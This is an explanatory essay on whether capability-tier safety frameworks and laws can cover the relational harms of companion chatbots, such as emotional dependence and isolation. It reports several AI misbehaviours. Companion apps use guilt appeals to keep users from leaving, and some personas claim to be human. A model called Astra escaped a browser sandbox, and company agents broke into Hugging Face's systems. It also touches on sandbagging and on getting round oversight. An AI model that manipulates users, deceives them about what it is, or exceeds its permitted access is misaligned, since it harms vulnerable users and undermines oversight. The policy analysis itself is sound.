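# Capability tiers and the relational harms of companion chatbots

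## Companion chatbots, relational harms and capability tiers

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for sustained friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker designed it for that. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Some users have become dependent or isolated, and families have blamed chatbots for a few users' deaths.

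Capability tiers come from a part of AI policy concerned with weapons and cyberattacks. Developers, and more recently legislators, sort the most advanced models into tiers by capability and require stronger safeguards for the higher tiers. Whether this approach can address the relational harms of companion chatbots is disputed, partly because some of the reported cases involve small or unremarkable models.

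### Two kinds of product

Dedicated apps such as Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Nomi offer users a character to befriend. They run on large language models, software that learns from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, describe how providers retrain such a model, or steer it with standing instructions, until it keeps a consistent personality. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, writes that a companion is built around a continuing relationship, whereas a session with an ordinary assistant closes once it has answered the question.

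People also use general assistants for company. *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026), an account of the companion business by the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude alongside dedicated companion apps. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) distinguished companions from "task-oriented" products such as ChatGPT, but that distinction has become harder to maintain. Using a survey of 202 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found people who wrote with Replika and confided in ChatGPT. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), assistants and companions increasingly share the same architecture, so only a companion's relational purpose, and the settings that serve it, distinguish it from an assistant.

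Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, define a companion by what it provides rather than by what its designer intended. This choice affects which products a rule would cover. Adam Raine, whose death figures in much of the recent debate, had talked at length with ChatGPT, which a rule confined to apps sold as companions would not have covered.

Five features help build attachment. A persona gives the chatbot a consistent name and temperament, and some personas deny being software. In *The Ticker Tape*, the law scholar Andelka Phillips describes asking characters on Character.AI in November 2026 whether they were human; one answered yes, and an Oscar Wilde character called itself "quite human, I assure you". *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) had reported the company's bankruptcy in October.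 Memory carries personal details from one conversation into the next. Chatbots also express affection through endearments. Many apps send messages first, and voice makes the exchange feel more like a call with a friend. Replika's store listing advertises better memory, "proactive check-ins", voice calls and video.

People respond to these cues even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. Fraser and colleagues cite a long line of psychological research in which language, interactivity and a recognisable social role were enough to trigger social responses automatically. Attachment is not harmful in itself. Some users say companions have eased their loneliness and even suicidal thoughts, and many keep their human friendships.

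### Relational harm

Relational harm comes from the pattern of a person's relationship with a chatbot over time, rather than from any single output. In an invented example, Maya, a student new to a city, talks to a companion chatbot every evening. In the first week she is tired and unsure about a classmate's dinner invitation, and the chatbot replies that a quiet night in is fine. A few weeks later she has quarrelled with her sister, and it replies that she deserves people who listen. By the third month it greets her by saying it has missed her. A kind friend could have written any of these messages. But whenever Maya wavered between the chatbot and another person, its reply made it a little easier to stay in, and by spring she has stopped answering her sister and cannot settle a worry without the app.

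A test that grades one reply at a time would pass every message Maya received. Nguyen and colleagues observe that most safety evaluations of language models work this way, checking whether the model refuses a dangerous request or produces a harmful answer, and so can miss risks that build up across benign exchanges.

Two recent taxonomies of such harms have opposite starting points. Knox and colleagues start with traits of the system, describing four in detail and fourteen briefly. They link each trait to possible causes, such as training a model to maximise engagement, and to possible harms, such as reduced autonomy. They acknowledge that most of these links are hypotheses. By their definition, a companion harms someone who ends up worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is demanding because an app could relieve a user's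 loneliness and still count as harmful if a feasible redesign would have done so without isolating them.

Nguyen and colleagues study the user's side of the conversation. They used the research literature to list 14 behaviours that may signal overreliance and, separately, 35 harms to the individual, to particular relationships or to wider social life. They then applied both lists to conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI. Keeping the lists separate mattered because most of the conversations with signs of overreliance contained no visible harm. They use "relational harm" more broadly than the definition above, to cover any adverse outcome that arises through the interaction, including brief anger at a clumsy reply. They exclude distress that has other causes and that the user only reports to the chatbot.

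Four main kinds of harm emerge from the two lists.

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that persists at a cost to the person's wellbeing, choices or human relationships. OpenAI calls this problem "emotional reliance", but Nguyen and colleagues use that phrase neutrally, for turning to an AI for comfort, and reserve "emotional overreliance" for reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. A user might, for example, let the chatbot decide whether they should leave a partner. Knox and colleagues add that these relationships lack a natural end. Replika users have described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by leaving its account idle. The loss can be severe when the provider ends the relationship. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

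Maya's trouble with her sister is an example of the displacement of human ties. In transcripts, this harm appears when users say that the AI understands them as nobody else does, or that they no longer need to talk to their friends. Some systems openly encourage it. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user whose companion had said several times that it would prefer the user not to date anyone else. Other systems may contribute to it if a companion that never takes offence makes ordinary friends seem like hard work. This harm is also hard to observe, because transcripts contain little evidence of the dinners a user skipped.

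Chatbots can also reinforce delusions or thoughts of self-harm. The usual explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Agreement that is harmless in a conversation about a film is dangerous when the user believes in a conspiracy or wants to die, and a companion may go on agreeing for months. Fraser and colleagues list the death of a Belgian father after exchanges on Chai that reinforced his suicidal thinking, and Jaswant Chail's attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after conversations with a Replika-based chatbot. They treat such incidents as sentinel events, which seems right, because the incidents reveal a plausible mechanism but do not establish that companion chatbots generally cause extreme outcomes.

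The remaining kind is manipulation to keep the user talking. Knox and colleagues cite an analysis of popular companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that the apps commonly answered some form of "goodbye" with guilt appeals, hints that the user was about to miss something, or language implying that the user could not leave without permission. One such reply is a nuisance, but getting them every night works against the user's attempts to stop. A provider that earns more from longer sessions has little reason to remove them.

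### How a capability tier works

A capability tier is a range of model capability for which a framework requires specific safeguards, and its capability threshold is the level where that range begins. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published frameworks for severe risks. Nine of them set capability thresholds. The procedure has four steps, and biological weapons are the standard example.

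The developer begins with a threat model, a plausible route from the AI system to a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, explains in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that analysts may start from an outcome, such as the deployment of a biological weapon, and examine how a model might enable it. They specify who the attacker is, which tasks that person cannot do alone, and which of those tasks a model could help with.

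Anthropic set a threshold based on this threat model in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches it if the model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy such weapons. A model reaches a higher threshold if it could substantially strengthen the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. A model that has passed only the lower threshold is in the tier between them.

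An evaluation then determines which tier a model belongs in. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much novices benefit from access to the model, and tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Evaluators try to draw out everything the model can do, because an attacker would do the same and a less thorough test would put the model in too low a tier.

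If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer must apply safeguards. These include security against theft of the model's weights (the numerical values needed to run it) and barriers that keep ordinary users from reaching the dangerous ability. The developer must also judge whether these measures reduce the risk enough. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure, and sees its advantage as letting developers prepare for dangers that have not yet materialised without taking every precaution now.

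These company frameworks have since become a foundation for law, including California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### Capability, propensity and exposure

Unlike the attacker in the biological example, Maya does not want to misuse the model, and nobody else in her story is trying to extract anything dangerous from it. Separating three things that discussions of risk often conflate helps show what this means for tiers.

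Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. Propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary use. Exposure is how many people use a system, how often, for how long, and how vulnerable they are.

A risk can rise through capability, propensity or exposure. Capability raises it if a new model can work out from a year of conversations which appeal will keep a particular user from logging off, and its predecessor could not. Propensity raises it if an update makes a model more flattering but no more capable. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it made the model too flattering. Exposure raises the risk if an unchanged app moves from ten thousand curious adults to ten million lonely teenagers.

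The risk from biological weapons depends mainly on capability, because one determined person with a sufficiently capable model could do enormous damage and would try to get around any reluctance trained into it. Relational harm depends much more obviously on propensity and exposure, because it happens to users during normal use. How far it also depends on capability is an empirical question. Capability tiers can still reflect propensity. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers must define their tiers by capabilities but may also take "model propensities" into account.

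### The question and five answers

Any rule needs a trigger that determines which systems it covers, such as training compute, purpose, number of users or users' age. A compute threshold is a trigger based on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. Training compute roughly indicates capability, but not how a product treats its users. Rules also vary in what they require. Licensing requires a provider to get official permission before offering a product or service. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to users, whatever the product's tier.

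People disagree about whether schemes of tiers and licences can capture relational harm, largely because they disagree about whether the harm grows with capability, how large it is, what causes it, and whether anyone can test for it before release. Some would keep capability tiers for catastrophic harm, where the tiers fit best, and handle companions through other rules. Others would add manipulation and emotional dependence to the existing tiers because they expect more capable models to be better at causing both. A third group would keep tiers and licences but base them on a product's use, audience and reach. Advocates of general duties, including Fraser and colleagues, would place obligations such as a duty of care on every provider of companion chatbots, however capable the model. Those who favour light regulation think the evidence of harm is too thin, and the benefits to users too real,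 to justify much new law yet.

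## The case for keeping capability tiers to catastrophic harm

Supporters of narrow tiers want to reserve them for rare, severe and hard-to-reverse events because the measures they trigger are burdensome. They can accept that relational harm matters and still argue that halting a training run or locking down a model's weights makes sense when the alternative might be an epidemic, and that a framework that also had to address loneliness would handle both problems worse. The largest AI developers built their frameworks on this reasoning, and lawmakers in California and New York have mostly followed them.

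### Reasons for a narrow scope

The Frontier Model Forum considers these frameworks most useful for risks with four features. First, the model adds danger that existing tools, such as search engines, do not. Second, the harm could be severe and very large in scale. Third, there is a credible, even if unlikely, path to that harm. Fourth, the effects could be instantaneous or irreversible, which leaves a developer little warning or time to react.

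Most of the argument rests on speed and irreversibility. If a developer can learn about a problem from complaints and fix it with an update, it can release a model and watch what happens. Nobody can recall a pathogen, so a developer has to act on forecasts of that kind of harm before any occurs, and some of those forecasts will be wrong. Supporters accept a few unnecessary pauses to avoid a catastrophe, but they see no reason to accept them for a harm that builds up over months and that users, families and researchers can notice as it develops.

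The forum also makes an argument about resources. Industries such as nuclear energy and finance separate the risks they can manage routinely from those that need exceptional precautions. Britain's National Risk Register, which the forum cites, reserves its catastrophic class for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds. Under the forum's approach, developers handle lesser AI risks through ordinary risk management, which many already have.

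Another argument is that governments generally agree that chemical weapons and attacks on power grids are dangerous, and international law already covers some of these threats. The forum contrasts them with other AI risks, such as emotional dependence, which people may see differently from one culture to another. If a widower talks to a chatbot every night, one of his children may think he is consoled and the other may think he is ill. Anyone setting a threshold would have to decide which of them is right.

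The worry about blurring the tiers is that they would lose their force if models crossed them often. A developer can keep a promise to stop work at a threshold that models seldom cross. If popular products had already passed a threshold for dependence, the developer would have to withdraw them or start granting exceptions. Staff who had grown used to exceptions for companion chatbots might then grant one for a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. This prediction about how institutions behave may be wrong. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the milder point that a high bar gives the most severe risks "attention commensurate with their magnitude".

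### The tiers at work in 2026

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework covers three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well.

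No model had reached Critical before the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for an unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also escaped the protective sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

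In a separate incident that did not involve Astra, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to both events. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. New monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

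Few companies would accept burdens like these for every kind of harm, which supports a narrow scope. But the tiers had problems even with catastrophic harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A safeguard that depends on an estimate of capability fails when the estimate is too low. OpenAI had also expected in 2025 to update its framework before any model reached the Critical tier, but Astra reached it before the update.

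OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version yet. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training runs as still in progress. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assesses the three tracked categories of version 2. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both new models are Critical for cyber and High for biological and chemical capabilities. The August announcement covered monitoring, alignment and security, and did not mention dependence or any other relational risk. Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy limited to catastrophic risks when it rewrote the policy in February.

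### Emotional dependence under OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose many users end up like Maya, the student in the earlier example who stopped answering her sister.

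A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables. For one person, the pathway is easy to describe, since a chatbot that remembers everything and never takes offence could draw her away from other people, and in the worst case she harms herself. Enough such cases together could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If a companion had 50 million users and one in 25,000 came to grave harm through it, 2,000 people would be gravely harmed. Nobody has established such a rate, but plausibility does not require proof. The requirement that the harm be "enabled by frontier AI" is a bigger obstacle, because people have become dependent on chatbots well behind the frontier.

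Relational harms have more trouble meeting the measurability criterion, which calls for capability evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm. OpenAI's evaluators try to elicit a model's full capability by using its strongest settings and a version that hardly ever refuses. This might show how skilfully a model could deepen Maya's attachment if instructed to, but nobody gave her chatbot that instruction. A weaker model that told her every evening it had missed her could score lower and do her more damage. Tests of ordinary behaviour would track this harm more closely, but they measure propensity rather than capability.

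Whether relational harms are severe enough depends mostly on OpenAI's threshold, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Families have blamed chatbots for a few deaths, but the criterion requires only a plausible threat model, so the small number of known cases does not rule these harms out. OpenAI also does not require all the deaths to come from one event, and it does not explain what counts as a grave injury. If years of severe isolation counted, the 2,000 users in the calculation above might meet the threshold.

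An outcome is "net new" if nobody could have brought it about, at the same scale or cost, with tools that existed before frontier AI. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of the baseline. Replika launched in 2017, and by 2021 its users had been forming attachments for years. People becoming dependent on a chatbot is therefore not a new outcome, but tens of millions of people becoming dependent on cheap, fluent companions that talk aloud may be. The result depends on how the outcome is worded and which year is chosen. The Frontier Model Forum describes an alternative to a fixed baseline, which is to assess how much risk a model adds to what is already available. That would exclude dependence more firmly, since one more companion adds little to a crowded market.

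Relational harms fail the last criterion most clearly, again because of their nature. Dependence takes months to develop, and much of it is reversible. Maya can ring her sister, and a provider can soften a persona or withdraw an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But suicide is irreversible, and abruptly removing a companion can cause grief of its own, as it did for users of Soulmate. Even then, a provider that learns of one death can act to prevent others, which may not be possible once a virus is spreading.

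OpenAI could make dependence on chatbots fit its severity and novelty criteria by lowering the severity threshold and changing the baseline date. But to accommodate dependence on measurability and speed, it would need a different kind of instrument, one that tests ordinary behaviour and follows users for months after release. This is the best argument for keeping capability tiers to catastrophic harm, because it holds even if relational harm is very serious.

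A critic might question giving speed so much weight, since cigarettes take decades to kill and still kill millions of people a year. But governments have dealt with cigarettes through taxes, advertising bans and age limits, and a supporter of narrow tiers can recommend similar measures for companion chatbots.

### Models built from weaker models

OpenAI does not put every model through the full procedure. Under its framework, a model that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or quantizing one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on selected examples. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run.

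Testing only the parent model is sensible for weapons. If the parent cannot help a novice make a pathogen, a cheaper copy is unlikely to manage it, and testing every copy would take evaluators away from the models that matter.

For companions, the exemption covers fine-tuning, the step that may create the risk. Fine-tuning is one way to give a companion its persona, and a few thousand sample conversations might teach a model to sound hurt whenever the user says goodnight. Its abilities in biology and hacking would stay about the same, so its tier would too. An evaluator looking for a significant increase in capability would have no reason to evaluate the model again.

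Removing the exemption would not achieve much on its own. The framework binds only OpenAI, so it does not apply to a company that fine-tunes somebody else's downloadable model. The exemption may also matter less than it did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, including Luna, the cheapest, as High for both cyber and biological and chemical risk. A companion that OpenAI derived from Luna would therefore not qualify for the exemption. It would have protections against hackers and weapon makers, but none against what was happening to a user like Maya.

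### Compute thresholds, state laws and licences

Legislators who adopted the same idea needed triggers that a regulator could check, and have relied heavily on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

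A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For a small model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

A model trained with about a fourteenth of the compute in the EU threshold can hold a fluent conversation. Fine-tuning it into a companion on 100 million tokens would add about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original amount. European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than creating a persona requires.

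The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on public health or on society as a whole, if they can spread at scale, so dependence among millions of users could arguably qualify. However, the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, so it matters whether dependence requires an advanced model at all. The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, so the threshold is not an absolute limit.

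California's Senate Bill 53 is narrower. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU figure, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

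A threshold of fifty deaths is far lower than OpenAI's threshold of thousands, but it would still not cover companion chatbots. If sixty users of one app killed themselves in separate homes over a year, the law would not apply, because the deaths did not occur in a single incident and fit none of the listed forms.

New York's RAISE Act began with slightly different terms. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from a model committing crimes without meaningful human intervention. It also counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its parent was one and the distillation was expensive, which would have addressed part of the gap for derived models. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close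 to California's law.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the laws in California and the EU. It sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It also covers "harmful manipulation", by which OpenAI mainly means influence operations and election interference, but sets no tiers for it.

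None of these laws requires developers to obtain a licence. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI development above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensing would have been the strictest requirement, because developers could not proceed without permission. But Altman also wanted to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects. Such an exemption makes licensing more acceptable to industry, but it would also exclude many of the firms that make companion apps from the scheme.

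### A weaker gate for everything else

OpenAI has committed not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Because the tiers leave out dependence, the framework contains no such commitment for a model that makes people dependent. Suppose that, shortly before a launch, testers found that a new voice mode left lonely users far more attached to the chatbot and less willing to see friends. OpenAI might well delay the release, but version 2 of the framework would not require it to. The same 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the framework, a change that the press covered (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

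Defenders of the narrow view reply that other safety processes cover these harms. OpenAI writes that its wider safety work addresses many risks that fall short of severe harm, and that it studies its models' "relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. It has also scored models for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers mental health under health, separately from its chapter on the tiers. It includes tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad responses over a conversation. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also included a test called MentalHealthBench. Both documents have separate tests for users under 18.

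OpenAI's testing practice offers a good technical reason to keep mental-health evaluations separate from capability assessments. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs safety evaluations, including those for mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most people use the models that way. It runs capability assessments at the highest. A team that moved mental-health tests into the capability procedure without changing the reasoning settings would be testing the model under conditions that few distressed users experience.

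OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks are easier to address by monitoring a product after release than by evaluating a model beforehand. This argument seems to apply more strongly to dependence than to influence operations, because dependence develops through use. Testing before release may therefore miss most of it.

The reply is only partly convincing. OpenAI tests for some of these problems before release, but the tests do not show that a bad result would stop a launch, as OpenAI's tiers require for weapons. With monitoring after release, some users also come to harm before the company reacts. Supporters can accept that when the harm is reversible, but their argument is weaker when the user is a suicidal teenager.

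The argument is weaker still outside the large laboratories. OpenAI has staff who write mental-health benchmarks and investigate incidents. The twelve companies that METR found with frontier safety frameworks do not include the makers of Replika, Character.AI or Chai, and a small app may have no other safety process. So the case for narrow tiers is persuasive about what tiers are good for, but anyone who accepts it and also wants to protect people who use companion chatbots needs another rule for the companies the tiers leave out.

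## The case for adding manipulation and dependence to the tiers

Others argue that the tiers should include a model's ability to change what people believe and do, alongside biology and hacking, and that developers should measure this ability before release. OpenAI took this position in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. Google and the EU's code of practice now include manipulation but have no tier for emotional dependence.

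Manipulation and dependence are separate problems. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence and leaves the person to judge it. Someone can become dependent on a chatbot that uses neither kind of persuasion. When Maya's companion told her that a quiet night in was fine, it was hardly trying to change her mind. A tier for manipulation would catch a companion that pleads with users to stay, but it could miss one that users come to depend on because it is always available.

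### Persuasion in OpenAI's framework

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Part of OpenAI's concern about persuasion was that strong persuasion takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, while a model could produce any content up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore graded models mainly by the level of human persuasion they could match.

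| Level | Persuasive power of the model's content | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible impact, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | A typical op-ed, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Significant help for biased journalism, political campaigns and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
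| Critical | Enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or lower. OpenAI called the thresholds speculative.

This scale would have been a poor fit for companions. Its upper levels concern elections and states. A Critical model must be able to persuade almost anyone, but a companion may do most of its damage among the people who are easiest to persuade. A chatbot that talked one lonely user in a thousand out of seeing friends would be far below Critical. Still, the scale did cover interactive conversation, and people acting against their own interests is a fair description of what a manipulative companion causes.

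In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, saying that persuasion risks did "not fit the criteria for inclusion" in a framework limited to severe harm. It said that its rules already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, and that its staff investigated misuse such as influence operations. It also thought that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws on tracing where digital content comes from.

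In the same passage, OpenAI said it still studied its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities". This supports the case for wider tiers, because OpenAI was describing the ability to relate to users as a capability. Most of its other reasons concern politics and do not apply to companions. For example, tracing a video's origin does not help a user who already knows she is talking to a chatbot.

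OpenAI could have kept persuasion at a lower rank. The same revision created "research categories" for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but did not yet meet its five criteria, and OpenAI promised to develop threat models and tests for them. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks there, but not persuasion. Two of the categories cover a model's propensity as well as its ability. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on safety tests than in real use. So OpenAI was willing to study propensities within the framework.

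The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected strongly to the removal. The only technical ground he could find for it was the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted that a harm people can deal with after it starts may not need this kind of framework. But he argued that persuasion could prevent people from doing so, because those a model had persuaded might not want to stop it. A model at the old Critical level could presumably convince people that it was not at that level. He also doubted that society could respond to such a model even with advance warning.

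Mowshowitz's argument applies only partly to companions. An attached user may defend the chatbot and never complain, so a provider that relies on complaints could hear very little from the people it has harmed most. But he was worried about a model that could also win over the people who might correct it. Maya's sister is not attached to the chatbot and can see what has happened. His argument therefore better supports looking for dependence early, without waiting for users to report it, than the drastic measures that a Critical rating would bring.

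Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, came closer to the relational problem when she told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" for some individuals, among them children and people who know little about AI. In her view, harm to one person can be grave even without thousands of casualties. An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous defended OpenAI, saying that persuasion was difficult to evaluate before release and more ambivalent than the other risks. As an example of this ambivalence, Goldman and Kahn cite a finding by researchers at Cornell and MIT that conversations with chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories.

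### Google's manipulation level

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google was adding manipulation. The current wording is in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over the course of its interactions with people in certain high-stakes settings. This must also result in additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google labels the level "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and it may change the level substantially.

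This definition is promising for companions because it allows for influence that builds up. But Google classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that threat actors use a model's capabilities to cause harm, and its safeguards reflect this. For each critical level, Google recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights. For manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced groups outside government from stealing or altering the weights. Google has a separate process for released models, with measures such as safety training, monitoring, verifying users and detecting jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards).

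Most of these measures protect the public from a bad user. Maya is a legitimate user, and her provider did not steal the model. Better security for the weights would not change what the chatbot tells her, although safety training might.

Google decided against stricter security partly because of the "lower velocity" of manipulation harms, and partly because society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI excludes harms that develop slowly and can be remedied, whereas Google sets a threshold for them but requires less security for the model weights. Google's approach answers one of the main worries about wider tiers, that they would bring emergency measures to problems that do not need them.

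Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. In an announcement updated in April 2026, Flynn and colleagues write that the levels are meant to help spot less extreme risks sooner. Google has set one for CBRN threats and another for stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to understand its surroundings and get round basic oversight. When a model reaches a tracked level, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards but does not require a safety case, the fuller argument it requires at a critical level. Manipulation has no tracked level yet, but Google writes that it may add more levels as its threat modelling develops.

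In principle a relational tier could go here without anyone having to show that dependence might kill thousands of people. Google also already considers factors other than capability in some cases. It can accept a model that has reached the stealth level if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. It also considers the scope of a release when judging misuse, because a small private release may carry much less risk than a public one.

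Under Google's framework, propensity (how a model behaves) and exposure (how many people use it) affect the decision only after the model has reached a capability level. A model that has reached none is acceptable, so a weak model that discouraged users from leaving would pass before anyone had considered either factor.

Google has kept testing for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a separate assessment of manipulation, with independent external testing. But the report organises its evaluations of misuse safeguards under cybersecurity and CBRN headings, with no heading for manipulation.

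### DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the method that Google used to test Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards, and the rest exchanged at least five messages with the model. Both the cards and the model favoured one side, so the study compared two kinds of one-sided information. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every chat. They told it to use specific manipulative tactics with half of the chatting participants, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation with the other half.

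Participants then gave their view again and faced choices they believed had real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum (1,000 dollars in the United States) between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they could give up some of a bonus for a trial of a dietary supplement that the researchers had invented.

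The researchers measured efficacy by comparing how often people changed their beliefs or acted after chatting and after reading the cards. They measured propensity as the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. A second language model counted these replies in the policy conversations only, because the researchers had checked its accuracy on that subject.

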